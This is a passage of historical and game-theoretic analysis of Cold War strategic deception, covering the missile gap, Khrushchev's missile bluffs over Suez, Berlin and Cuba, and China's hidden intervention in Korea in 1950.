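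Soviet deception affected the forecasts. In June 1959 CIA analysts accepted Khrushchev's claim that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs. Ordinary secrecy probably helped the Soviets more, because it stopped Americans from checking such claims. The Soviets also had a spy, William Whalen, who worked for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff and had access to the estimates, so Khrushchev could find out what the Americans believed.

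But the timing suggests his claims were not the main cause. The agencies made their forecast of 500 missiles in 1957, more than a year before he announced mass production. Their forecasts for mid-1961 then fell while he kept boasting. The Soviet actions that most alarmed Americans in 1957, a missile test and a satellite launch, were real. His claims may have delayed the correction, but secrecy and those two successes would probably have produced a large overestimate even without them.

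The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people tend to fit unclear evidence into what they already believe. He also distinguished mistakes caused by expectations from those caused by wishes or interests. Expectations explain the CIA's forecasts better. The agency had no missiles to buy and stood to gain influence by proving the Air Force wrong, but it still expected far too many Soviet missiles because almost everyone there thought the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a first strike. The political scientist Jonathan Renshon has also treated the missile gap as a case of biased overestimation.

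It is hard to separate the Air Force's expectations from its self-interest, because an officer who sincerely feared the Soviet Union would also have wanted more bombers. But the Air Force's forecasts stayed the highest even as the evidence against them grew, as one would expect if self-interest was adding to the error.

Caution made the forecasts higher still. Garthoff explains that analysts thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only waste money. Suppose that being one missile short does nine times as much harm as having one too many. A planner should then prepare for a Soviet force so large that there is only a 10 percent chance of facing a bigger one. This is sensible as a plan but misleading as a forecast, especially if the officials who receive it add a safety margin of their own. (Analysts didn't exaggerate everything. In the mid-1950s they underestimated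 the Soviet force of medium bombers.)

Overestimates could also be dangerous. Garthoff criticizes American analysts for treating Soviet plans as fixed, when the Soviets might build more weapons in response to American ones. According to Naftali, Soviet records show that the country's leaders feared an American attack.

### What the United States built

The supposed gaps led to more spending, at least for a while. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested. After Sputnik the government started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs. In March 1961 Kennedy, now president, asked for more Polaris submarines, which carried nuclear missiles, and for double the capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs. American intelligence did not sharply lower its estimate of Soviet strength until six months later.

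The United States would have built much of this force anyway. In 1948, long before the Moscow air displays, a presidential commission called for 120 more bombers than President Harry Truman thought advisable. Work on the Atlas missile began before Sputnik, and the first one became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet ICBM went on duty. Polaris and Minuteman also made sense without a Soviet lead, because missiles under the sea or in underground silos could survive an attack that would destroy bombers on their runways.

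The buildup continued after the missile gap disappeared, which is the strongest evidence that the gap wasn't decisive. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines, although its leaders knew by then that they were well ahead. The gap probably made the buildup faster and a smaller force harder to defend politically. Its effect on the final numbers is hard to measure, because programs that began in a scare can gain supporters who still back them after the scare ends.

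In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson, who had questioned Dulles about the missile gap as a senator, praised satellite photography for showing how wrong the old guesses had been. "We were building things we didn't need to build," he said, according to *Missile gap*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) also treats the episode as a mistaken arms sprint. Soviet deployment leveled off at 209 ICBM launchers between 1963 and 1965, then grew quickly to 1,450 in 1971, the number the Air Force had forecast for 1966.

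### A disputed gap in 2026

American strategists now argue about a gap in theater nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges than ICBMs and often less explosive power. Russia and China have more of these weapons than the United States. In 2022, Admiral Charles Richard, who led the American nuclear forces, warned Congress of "a deterrence and assurance gap". He and others fear that a rival might use a small nuclear weapon in a regional war if it thought the United States had no comparable way to respond.

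Tilden (2026), in *Contriving Imaginary Gaps in Nuclear Deterrence*, compares this claim to the missile gap. Tilden, a former senior official in the American nuclear weapons program, argues that the United States could already answer such an attack with conventional forces or other nuclear weapons. He also thinks the warnings are risky. The Navy does not plan to have its new nuclear cruise missile until 2034, so officials who call it essential may be telling rivals that the United States will be vulnerable until then. Tilden cites Jervis, who noticed during the Cold War that Americans often exaggerated their own weakness to win support for a weapon.

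But the comparison with the missile gap is only partly right. In 1960 the dispute was about how many missiles the Soviets had, which could be checked by satellite. Tilden accepts that Russia and China have more theater weapons, but disagrees with Richard about whether their leaders would expect an American president to hold back, which photographs can't show.

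## Khrushchev's missile claims in the crises of 1956–1962

While American analysts argued about how many missiles the Soviet Union might build, Nikita Khrushchev spoke as though it already had them. He used the claim to press Western governments over Berlin until October 1961, when the Kennedy administration publicly rejected it. By the following summer he was secretly shipping missiles to Cuba.

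### Suez

In July 1956 Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal, which a mostly British- and French-owned company had run. Israel attacked Egypt at the end of October under a secret agreement with Britain and France, whose troops then landed to seize the canal. On November 5 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to all three governments. He told the French prime minister that the Soviet Union was prepared to use every modern kind of destructive weapon to stop the attack (Bulganin 1956, *Letter from Nikolai Bulganin to Guy Mollet on the Suez Crisis*). He asked the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, how Britain would fare if a stronger country attacked it with rockets. Britain and France accepted a ceasefire the next day.

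The Soviet Union could not have carried out the rocket threat. In a memoir released by the Department of Defense, a former American signals analyst points out that the SS-3 missile could not reach England and that the SS-4, which could, had never flown.

American pressure explains the British decision better than Khrushchev's threat does. Britain was spending its gold and dollar reserves to support the pound, and the United States would not help, or let the International Monetary Fund help, while the operation continued. Washington kept up the pressure after the ceasefire, and Britain agreed to a full withdrawal only in early December. The letters were four weeks old by then, so fear of rockets doesn't explain the timing well. Khrushchev nevertheless concluded that the threat had worked, and the Hudson Institute traces his taste for nuclear blackmail to this episode.

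The letters may have had some effect. A British intelligence officer told the same analyst years later that two of four air force squadrons in the Mediterranean had returned home immediately because of the threat. This is a secondhand account of one man's recollection, and moving aircraft to protect England is a much smaller step than giving up the canal. Bulganin had also proposed joint Soviet-American action in Egypt, which Washington rejected, according to Keesing's *Marshal Bulganin's Messages to President Eisenhower, Sir Anthony Eden, M. Mollet* (1956). The proposal suggests that the Soviet leaders were not eager to act alone.

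Soviet leaders could easily have concluded, wrongly, that their threat had made their enemies stop, because the enemies did so within about a day and much of the American pressure on them took place in private.

### What Khrushchev claimed and what he had

Khrushchev's claims became bolder over the next four years. At first he said only that the Soviet Union had the technology, then that its factories were producing the missiles, and finally that it had a stockpile. Mihalka (1982) collects many of these claims in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*.

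| Date | Khrushchev's claim | Soviet ICBMs ready for use |
|---|---|---|
| October 1957 | The country has all the rockets it needs, including long-range ones | None |
| February 1959 | Factories are producing ICBMs in series | None |
| November 1959 | The stockpile could wipe all probable enemies off the face of the earth | None |
| January 1960 | There are already enough rockets to destroy any attacker | The first were just entering service |
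| September 1960 | The Soviet Union is superior in ICBMs | No more than four |

He also said that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles "like sausages", as the Air & Space Forces Magazine recalls.

Khrushchev avoided saying how many ICBMs he had. When Americans suggested that he had few, a Soviet commentary replied that he had "enough", and that counting Soviet rockets from Washington was as useful as counting crows on a fence. A rival could not disprove that claim with a different figure. The defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, added that launch sites were easy to hide, which gave Americans a reason to keep believing in the missiles even when they couldn't find any.

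Part of the threat was real. According to Morgan (2023) in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, by 1962 the Soviet Union had more than 500 medium- and intermediate-range missiles that could hit most targets in Europe. Mihalka rejects some writers' suggestion that Khrushchev was boasting only about these missiles, because Soviet statements so clearly stressed rockets that could reach the United States.

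The Soviets could have supported the claims with dummy missiles, which their military writings recommended, but apparently they built none. Instead, they relied on other countries being unable to check the claims. This was one of the conditions for a successful bluff, but American satellites would soon make checking possible.

Khrushchev had a financial reason to exaggerate. According to the historian Timothy Naftali, speaking on a panel at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library, Khrushchev decided in late 1959 that the Soviet Union was spending too much on its armed forces and too little on consumers. He chose to put the military's money into missiles that would take years to develop, and to cut conventional forces in the meantime. In January 1960 he announced a reduction of 1.2 million troops in the same speech in which he claimed to have enough rockets to destroy any attacker.

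### Berlin

After defeating Germany in 1945, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union divided Berlin among themselves, although the city lay deep inside the Soviet occupation zone. In November 1958 Khrushchev demanded that the three Western powers withdraw their troops from West Berlin and let it become a demilitarized "free city". He said that if they didn't agree within six months, he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany and give it control of the routes to the city. The Western powers would then have to deal with East German officials, whose government they did not recognize, or force their way through. Khrushchev warned that the Soviet Union would defend East Germany if they used force.

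Khrushchev could sign a peace treaty with East Germany without missiles, but he needed them, or needed the West to believe he had them, to discourage it from sending an armed convoy to West Berlin afterwards.

The Western powers refused to leave Berlin, and the deadline passed in May 1959 without a treaty. Many officials in Washington believed the Soviets were building a large missile force but didn't expect it to become dangerous until 1960 or 1961. The United States already had bombers that could devastate the Soviet Union. Soviet missiles would increase American losses in a war but wouldn't protect the Soviet Union from those bombers, so Khrushchev's missile claims gave little reason to think he would fight over Berlin.

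Suppose the West valued its position in Berlin at 1 and put the harm from a nuclear war at 100. It should then refuse to leave if it thinks the chance that refusing leads to war is below 1 percent. If Soviet missiles doubled the harm, that limit would fall to 0.5 percent. Believing Khrushchev's missile claims would therefore change a government's decision only if it put the chance of war between 0.5 and 1 percent. A government confident enough that he would back down could believe everything he said about missiles and still refuse to leave.

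The Western governments also thought they would lose far more than West Berlin if they left it. West Germany had joined NATO in 1955, and its leaders would have had little reason to trust American promises if the United States had abandoned the city.

Khrushchev did get negotiations. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, went to Moscow in February 1959 and pressed his allies to hold a summit. At a foreign ministers' conference in Geneva that summer, the Western powers offered to limit their garrisons in Berlin to about 11,000 men, roughly the number already there. In September Khrushchev became the first Soviet leader to visit the United States, and he dropped his deadline after meeting Eisenhower. The summit he wanted opened in Paris in May 1960 but collapsed at once, because the Soviets had just shot down the U-2. Bird and Bird include an account by two CIA analysts, who thought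 NATO's united response had defeated this first campaign. The allies agreed on staying in Berlin, but Macmillan was more eager than the others to bargain.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the missile claims. Soviet and East German troops surrounded West Berlin and greatly outnumbered its garrison, so any Soviet leader could have caused a crisis there.

Khrushchev tried again when he met President Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. According to Naftali, he had decided before he left Moscow to issue another ultimatum. When officials asked him to approve presents for the Kennedys, he remarked that one could give gifts even before a war. Kennedy felt he had done badly at the meeting, but he had conceded nothing on Berlin. Over the summer he increased American forces and called up reservists. Naftali thinks a lower estimate of Soviet missile strength in June may have helped Kennedy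 stand firm. The historian John Prados, another member of the panel, replied that the June estimate had not changed much.

Khrushchev's most urgent problem was that East Germans were leaving through Berlin. Morgan reports that between 2.8 and 4 million people had gone to the West since 1945, perhaps one East German in six. On August 13 East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall, which stopped them. Kennedy had already told an adviser that he could get NATO to defend West Berlin but not East Berlin, so the Wall could succeed without a missile bluff. On October 17 Khrushchev withdrew his new deadline, and the Western troops stayed.

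### Aggression or fear

*Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965), a study for RAND, described the missile claims as a deliberate attempt to deceive the West for political gain. Horelick and Rush could compare Soviet threats with what Soviet forces could do, but they had to infer Khrushchev's motives largely from public statements. Four decades later, Naftali and the Russian historian Aleksandr Fursenko had much better evidence for their book *Khrushchev's Cold War*. They used Politburo and Soviet intelligence documents that had previously been closed to historians, according to HistoryNet.

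The newer evidence supports the older conclusion that Khrushchev knew he was exaggerating. It also shows that he and his colleagues were not planning a first strike, and that they expected the United States to take advantage of Soviet weakness if Washington learned of it. Naftali compares such rulers to puffer fish, which make themselves look bigger when they are frightened.

But fear of an attack alone doesn't explain why Khrushchev issued two ultimatums over Berlin. Naftali himself says that Khrushchev meant to frighten other countries into concessions without going to war. In January 1962, Khrushchev told his colleagues that policy should be like a meniscus, the curved surface of a liquid that stands slightly above the rim of a glass without spilling. Otherwise, he said, "we let the enemy live peacefully." The archives add a defensive motive to the one that Horelick and Rush described.

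### The American choice

Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told the broadcaster WGBH that he and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had concluded in February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favor. McNamara said so at an informal meeting with reporters. This embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had just won an election in which he had warned of a gap in the Soviets' favor. After the intelligence agencies cut their estimate in September, the administration had to decide how openly to contradict Khrushchev.

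The United States had reasons not to dispute Khrushchev's missile claims publicly. As long as he thought the Americans believed him, he had less reason to camouflage his few launchers or hurry to build more. Meanwhile, the United States could plan privately for the force he actually had. A detailed denial would also show him how good American intelligence was.

States face the same problem when they consider showing a rival their forces. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could duplicate it, and also if the rival may be unable to counter it. American satellites seem to fit both conditions. More were on the way, the Soviets could not yet shoot them down, and launch sites for rockets as big as the SS-6 were hard to hide. The United States also had less of a secret to protect, because the Soviets had known since they captured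 the U-2's pilot that Americans were photographing their territory.

Staying silent was also risky, because Khrushchev might push too far over Berlin if he believed that his claims had frightened the West. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Gilpatric named the NATO allies as a second audience. The administration wanted them to build up their conventional forces, and they were unlikely to do so if they thought the Soviets were about to win the nuclear competition.

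Kennedy read the speech in advance, and Gilpatric delivered it to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, on October 21, 1961. Gilpatric said the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. After a Soviet surprise attack, he said, it could still strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in striking first. Time printed long excerpts of the speech. According to The American Prospect (1994), the United States could deliver more than 3,400 nuclear bombs.

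In those excerpts Gilpatric gave no count of Soviet missiles and did not mention satellites. He hinted at how much he knew by saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to accept Kremlin boasts at face value (quoted in Realtime 1960s). American officials then briefed NATO governments and showed them photographs. According to Weapons and Warfare, the officials could expect Soviet spies to hear about these briefings. The administration could therefore expect its evidence to reach Khrushchev even though it had not published it.

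Naftali finds it odd that nobody proposed telling Khrushchev privately. The president and his brother Robert already had a secret channel to him, and a private message would have spared him a public humiliation. Naftali doesn't call the speech reckless, and he admits that nobody can know whether Khrushchev would have reacted better. A private message would have done nothing for the allies. Gilpatric visited the British, Italian and West German defense ministers soon after the speech and found them easier to deal with because he could cite facts that were now public.

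Gilpatric's speech reached Moscow during a Communist Party congress at which Khrushchev was already quarreling with the Chinese. Malinovsky moved his own speech up to October 23, dismissed Gilpatric's as petty, and told the delegates that the threat did not frighten them. He also accused the Americans of preparing a surprise attack. But the Soviet claims soon became more modest. In January 1962 Malinovsky said that Kennedy had admitted the two sides were equal in strength, and that he himself was willing to accept this. In May Khrushchev also cited Kennedy as saying the two sides were equal, but added that the Soviet side was really stronger because peace-loving people everywhere belonged to it.

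### From exposure to Cuba

The bluff had let Khrushchev get by with a small missile force until his engineers produced a better one. Naftali says Khrushchev had no national security strategy left once it failed. Khrushchev told his colleagues that the Americans would now use their strength to frighten others into concessions, as the Soviets had been doing with theirs. He decided to increase the pressure on the Americans around the world.

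In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba, where Fidel Castro's government had become a Soviet ally. The plan included 24 SS-4 medium-range missiles and 16 SS-5 intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had plenty of these, and from Cuba they could reach much of the United States. Morgan estimates that the deployment would have doubled or tripled the number of land-based Soviet warheads able to hit American territory, though the Soviets would still have been far behind the United States.

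Historians have proposed several motives:

- **The missile balance.** Advisers had told Khrushchev that he would need years to catch up in ICBMs. Missiles in Cuba offered a quick and fairly cheap partial substitute.
- **The defense of Cuba.** The United States had sponsored a failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Castro by covert action. In 1962 American forces rehearsed an invasion to remove a dictator named Ortsac, which is Castro spelled backward.
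- **Berlin.** Kennedy and his advisers suspected at first that Khrushchev wanted to exchange the missiles for a Western withdrawal from the city.

The Berlin explanation has few supporters now, mainly because Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis. Morgan ranks the missile balance and the defense of Cuba together as the chief motives, and doubts that either would have been enough alone. Khrushchev gave both motives in his memoirs. He also resented the 15 American Jupiter missiles in Turkey and needed a success after setbacks at home.

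The choice of weapons is evidence that Khrushchev wanted to improve the missile balance as well as defend Cuba. The Soviets also sent combat regiments, fighter aircraft and antiaircraft missiles, which could help resist an invasion without threatening targets deep in the United States. But Cuba is 90 miles from Florida, and no force the Soviets could supply by sea would have held out long against a full American attack. Only a threat to American cities might have prevented one. The two motives therefore supported each other, and Khrushchev may not have separated them.

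Before October 1961, Khrushchev could hope to wait several years for better ICBMs while the West overrated the ones he had. Gilpatric's speech did not create the missile imbalance or the American hostility to Castro, but it made waiting less attractive by exposing Soviet weakness. Naftali regards the Cuban crisis as the eventual outcome of the resulting insecurity. *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961* excerpts the memoir in which Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who drafted part of the speech, accepted some of the blame for the crisis. The speech probably contributed to the crisis, though it came after the Bay of Pigs invasion and more than half a year before Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba.

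### Hiding first and announcing later

In Cuba, Khrushchev hid weapons he did have. He planned to announce the missiles once they were ready, at the United Nations in November, after the American congressional elections. Missiles that nobody knows about can't deter an invasion or impress a rival. But if he had announced them before shipping them, the United States could have stopped the ships. He needed to hide them while they were still vulnerable, before they could fire, much as Hitler had kept his air force officially secret until March 1935.

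The Soviets took great care to keep the shipments to Cuba secret. Ships' captains learned their destination from sealed orders opened at sea. In September the Soviet ambassador, whose own government had not told him about the missiles, assured the Americans that no offensive weapons would go to Cuba. The official news agency declared that Soviet rockets were so powerful that the country had no need to look for launch sites abroad. This statement repeated Khrushchev's old boast about ICBMs to help hide the deployment. He needed missiles in Cuba because the Soviet Union lacked the ICBM strength he had claimed.

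The concealment on the ground was much worse. The head of the Soviet rocket forces had assured Khrushchev that the missiles could pass for palm trees, but Soviet crews laid out the sites in the same pattern they used at home and left them uncamouflaged. A U-2 photographed the sites on October 14, before the whole force was in place. Khrushchev's son Sergei later said that his father had no thought-out plan for what to do if the missiles were discovered early.

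According to *Mind-Sets and Missiles* (Absher 2009), Khrushchev expected Kennedy to accept the missiles once they were in place, even though Kennedy had repeatedly stressed American nuclear superiority. The Americans had shown Khrushchev that they knew his real capability, but he still had a low opinion of Kennedy's resolve, based on the Bay of Pigs and Vienna. American intelligence made the opposite mistake, judging in September 1962 that Khrushchev would not risk deploying the missiles.

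Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba on October 22 and prepared to attack. Khrushchev agreed on October 28 to remove the missiles. In return he got a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that the Jupiters would leave Turkey. These concessions had some value, but he won them by deploying real missiles and seriously risking war.

### The account

The false claims gained Khrushchev rather little. They brought the Soviet Union prestige and probably made some Western leaders, especially Macmillan, more willing to talk, but they did not get Western troops out of Berlin. At Suez he won credit for a result that American pressure had mostly produced. The claims also helped him defend his troop cuts and wait for a better missile than the SS-6. He might have managed this with secrecy alone, since Sputnik had already convinced many Americans that the Soviets were ahead.

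The bluff may also have protected the Soviet Union while it was weak, as Khrushchev hoped. This is hard to test, because the absence of an attack could mean either that the bluff worked or that nobody intended to attack.

There is no good evidence that Khrushchev's claims delayed American armament, and American programs accelerated while he was making them. Naftali thinks Khrushchev didn't understand that he was encouraging the Americans to make the balance worse for him. Gorton (1980) similarly argues in *The Evolution of Soviet Strategic Arms, 1945-1972* that fear of nonexistent gaps led the United States to build a force that left the Soviets behind. But Khrushchev's claims can account for only part of this reaction, because the highest American forecasts of Soviet strength came before his boldest claims.

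Many other factors influenced the decision to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Kaplan told the Kennedy Library audience that the White House wanted 600, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 2,000 and Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000. McNamara told Kennedy that 1,000 was the lowest number he could get the chiefs to accept. Gilpatric attributed the Air Force's demands partly to its fear of falling behind the Navy, which had the Polaris submarines. Another argument for a large force was that the Soviets might start a major program later, and Khrushchev's earlier boasts must have made that easier to believe.

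The bluff hurt Khrushchev most by leaving him with little to fall back on when the Americans stopped believing him. He had cut his army and provoked the United States while his missile force was still small. His colleagues removed him from power in October 1964, partly because of the humiliation over Cuba, but they continued to exaggerate Soviet strength. Mihalka finds that Soviet leaders in the later 1960s boasted less about the number of their missiles and more about advanced weapons that were not yet ready, while they built the large ICBM force that Khrushchev had only claimed to have.

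## Hiding strength to strike by surprise: China in Korea, 1950

Germany before 1935 and Khrushchev in Cuba meant to hide their strength only until it was safe to show it. A state that expects to fight may instead hide its strength so that a rival underrates it and goes to war badly prepared. China surprised American forces in Korea this way in November 1950, although it had spent weeks trying to warn them off.

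### Why a strong state may want to look weak

In the games described so far, a strong state does better when its rival recognizes its strength. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) adds the possibility that the talks fail. Showing strength improves the deal a state can get, but it also gives the rival a reason to bring up more troops or change its plans.

Suppose A is strong and can get a settlement worth 0.6 by showing its strength. If A hides its strength, B refuses to concede and fights unprepared. A then wins with probability 0.75 and loses 0.1 in the war, so hiding is worth 0.65, more than the settlement.

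This depends on how much surprise adds to A's chance of winning. If A would beat a prepared B with probability 0.55, surprise adds 0.2. If surprise added only 0.1, the war would be worth 0.55 to A, and A should show its strength. Hiding is better only if surprise adds more than 0.15.

B would get 0.15 from the surprise war, so it would concede far more than 0.6 to avoid it. But A can't use this advantage in bargaining, because once A reveals it, B prepares, and war is then worth only 0.45 to A.

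In Slantchev's model, a strong state, A, hides by making the same modest demand that a weak one would make. It can't do this every time, because its rival, B, would learn to prepare against every state that made that demand. Suppose half of B's opponents are strong. Preparing lowers B's payoff by 0.05 and cancels the 0.2 that surprise would add for a strong opponent, but makes no difference against a weak one. B should then prepare if more than a quarter of the opponents making the modest demand are strong. To keep the share from rising above a quarter, a strong A can hide at most one time in three.

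If surprise added 0.4, B would prepare once one in eight of its quiet opponents was strong, and A could hide only one time in seven. In Slantchev's model, too, strong states feign weakness less often when successful deception would gain them more, because the rival takes more precautions.

If strong states always showed their strength, B could safely assume that a quiet opponent was weak. When they hide it one time in three, a quiet opponent still has a 25 percent chance of being strong. That is lower than the 50 percent B started with, but too high for B to feel safe.

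A state that hides its strength also loses a source of information. It can't treat its opponent's bold moves as evidence of strength, because it has worked to make that opponent overconfident. Slantchev thinks open debate may put democracies at a disadvantage, since their leaders find it harder to hide their resolve. Fearon, by contrast, had argued that democratic leaders gain from being easier to believe.

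### The warning through India

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950 and nearly overran it. On September 15 an American-led United Nations force under General Douglas MacArthur landed at Inchon, far behind the front, and the North Korean army soon collapsed. The United States then had to decide whether to stop at the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas, or advance north and unify the country.

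*Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) lists a series of Chinese warnings from late September. The most direct came on October 3, when the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, called in the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. According to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou said that if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, China could not sit by and would deal with the matter, but he did not say how. Panikkar pointed out that the Americans might cross within 12 hours, and that his own government would need 18 to do anything useful. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair.

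By the time the warning reached American embassies, it was more definite than in the Chinese transcript. Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told them that China would send troops into North Korea if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. Most American officials didn't believe the threat even in this clearer form.

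The Americans had several reasons to doubt China's warnings. China risked nothing by passing words through an ambassador, and the Americans distrusted Panikkar. China had not prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilized its economy. Anne Sartori's theory of reputations for honesty suggests that the warnings were also less credible because China had threatened that year to take Taiwan and had not done so. On October 14, MacArthur's intelligence staff wrote that the warnings were probably "diplomatic blackmail", according to *The Big Question*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history.

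The CIA also assumed that Moscow made the decisions for every communist country. On October 12 it judged that China probably would not intervene in force that year unless the Soviet Union had decided on a global war. Events seemed to support this judgment. A 1955 CIA study found that the agency had seen China fail to act after the Inchon landing, when UN troops crossed the 38th parallel, and when they reached the Yalu, the river between Korea and China, and had then apparently assumed that China would never act.

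The Americans knew that China had a large army nearby. MacArthur's staff counted 24 divisions near the Yalu crossings. They first misjudged China's resolve, and underestimated the size of its force in Korea only after troops had begun to cross.

Even if they had believed the threat, it might not have stopped them. Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, finds that even officials who doubted China would intervene grew more worried as the warnings accumulated. But Henderson (1950), in *The Ambassador in India (Henderson) to the Secretary of State*, reported telling an Indian official that hesitating in response to Chinese threats might encourage China to intervene. An official who thinks this way may respond to a more convincing threat by preparing for war, which is the danger in Slantchev's model.

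### The hidden army

On October 15 MacArthur met President Harry Truman on Wake Island, in the Pacific. According to the official notes, he said there was very little chance that China would intervene. He thought that China could get only 50,000 to 60,000 men across the Yalu, and that American aircraft would slaughter them if they marched on Pyongyang, the North Korean capital. By the U.S. Army's estimate, about 120,000 Chinese soldiers had already crossed or were on their way.

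Chinese leaders also took American air power seriously. They had asked Stalin for air cover and he had at first refused, so their troops moved at night and hid in the hills by day. The best-documented march came a few months later, in early 1951, but the first troops apparently moved in much the same way. On that march, an army of three divisions covered 286 miles on foot in 16 to 19 days. One division marched from seven in the evening until three in the morning and had to finish hiding its men and equipment by half past five. If the men had to move in daylight and an aircraft appeared, they had to stand still, and officers could shoot anyone who didn't.

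China also disguised the size of its units by calling an army a "unit" and a division a "battalion", so even truthful prisoners could seem to be describing a much smaller force. Publicly, it said the soldiers were volunteers.

Chinese troops first fought UN forces on October 25. They drove the main American army back, then broke off contact around November 6. The front stayed quiet, and American commanders' fear of a large intervention faded. On November 24 MacArthur began an offensive that he expected to end the war.

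His headquarters estimated that there were between 44,851 and 70,051 Chinese soldiers in Korea. Slantchev puts the true number at over 300,000. The Army's historian counts 30 divisions of about 10,000 men each, while officials in Washington that week believed there were 12 divisions of 6,300. Roughly four-fifths of Washington's error came from failing to detect 18 divisions, which had about 180,000 men. The rest, about 44,000 men, came from underestimating the size of the other 12.

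The Chinese counterattack began within days. It left the main American army fighting to survive and surrounded most of a Marine division. On November 28 MacArthur reported that he faced 200,000 Chinese troops and an entirely new war, though the actual number of troops was higher.

Concealment only partly explains the surprise. By November 23 the Americans on the western front had captured 96 Chinese soldiers from six different armies. According to Rose, American codebreakers had also intercepted an order for 30,000 maps of Korea, which Army intelligence thought would be enough for 30 divisions. But MacArthur's intelligence chief, General Charles Willoughby, argued that each division had probably sent only a battalion. Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu* accuses him of doctoring the intelligence so that MacArthur could advance to the Yalu. The Army's account puts more weight on honest disbelief.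 In either case, the night marches helped Willoughby's argument by keeping aerial photographs from confirming what the prisoners said.

The United States did not hide its strength. MacArthur later said he had assumed that China's knowledge of American air power would help keep China out of the war. Ellis (2026), in *The United States and the Causes of War*, counts China's entry as an American failure to deter. American air power affected China's actions mainly by giving its army a reason to hide.

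### Would China have fought anyway?

Slantchev assumes that China would have preferred to stop the Americans without a war. If China had wanted to fight, its secrecy would need no special explanation, since surprise is useful to a country that has already chosen war. He cites Chen's *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994) for the view that the Chinese were eager to fight, and rejects it.

Some evidence supports this rival reading. On August 4, when the fighting was still in the far south of Korea, Mao Zedong told his colleagues that China would have to help North Korea. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State* (1950) relays an Indian report that Chinese leaders thought an American advance into North Korea would be a step toward invading China and restoring Chiang Kai-shek, whom they had just defeated in a civil war. Leaders who believed this would have found it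 hard to trust any American promise to stop at the Yalu.

But if China was looking for an excuse to fight, it had no reason to make an exception for South Korean troops. Mao also hesitated. In Rose's account, he told Stalin on October 2 that China would intervene. According to later research in Chinese and Russian archives, he told Stalin the next day, and again on October 12, that it would not. On October 13, the party leadership decided to intervene even without Soviet support. This looks more like a government reluctant to fight the United States than one that had been determined to do so since August.

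Mao's hesitation is also a problem for Slantchev's explanation. When Zhou spoke to Panikkar, China may have sent no stronger signal because it had not yet decided whether to fight, rather than because it was hiding its resolve. The model better fits the weeks after mid-October, when Chinese armies were crossing into Korea and China could have revealed them.

Schelling thought that China might have persuaded the UN command to stop around Pyongyang by entering the war early, openly and in large numbers. This is possible, but American troops were already across the 38th parallel, and Slantchev himself thinks that war may have been unavoidable by November. If so, an open entry would have exposed Chinese troops to bombing and gained China little.

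In the earlier example, suppose showing its strength gives A only a one-in-three chance of getting the settlement worth 0.6, and otherwise A must fight a prepared B, which is worth 0.45. Showing strength is then worth 0.5 on average, so A does better by hiding if surprise adds more than 0.05 to the value of fighting. A state that thinks its rival has already decided to fight will therefore prefer secrecy even if surprise gives it very little advantage. China probably wanted to deter the Americans in early October, but by November it had good reason to think it couldn't.

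### Secret capabilities in peacetime

China hid an army that it expected to use within weeks. But in a long peacetime rivalry, a state may gain more by showing what it has. Holmes (2020) explains in *Article Review 145* that a reputation for strength can attract allies and weaken a rival's alliances for years. Holmes adds that secrecy can also make a weapon less effective, because the people who will use it get little realistic practice.

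Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, concentrate on capabilities that may stop working once the enemy knows about them. A new tank still works if the enemy has heard of it, but an electronic method of disabling missiles may fail because the enemy can fix the weakness it exploits. Green and Long use two tests, how easy a capability is to counter and how hard it is to replace, and a capability that is both should stay hidden. By these tests, American satellites were fairly safe to reveal in 1961.

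In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Telling the Soviets might have discouraged them from relying on the submarines, but American leaders kept the ability secret because they feared the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring later revealed the secret to the Soviets, who took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover even part of its ability to track the submarines.

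By Green and Long's tests, China had good reason to hide its armies in October 1950. Its infantry could still fight after the Americans discovered it, but American aircraft could attack it on the march, and China could not have replaced several armies quickly.

Sometimes a state can reveal that a weapon works without revealing how. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, were a real threat, while feeding them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. MacArthur, by contrast, could have started bombing the Chinese army as soon as he knew where it was.

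## Weapons that did not exist: Iraq, 1991–2003

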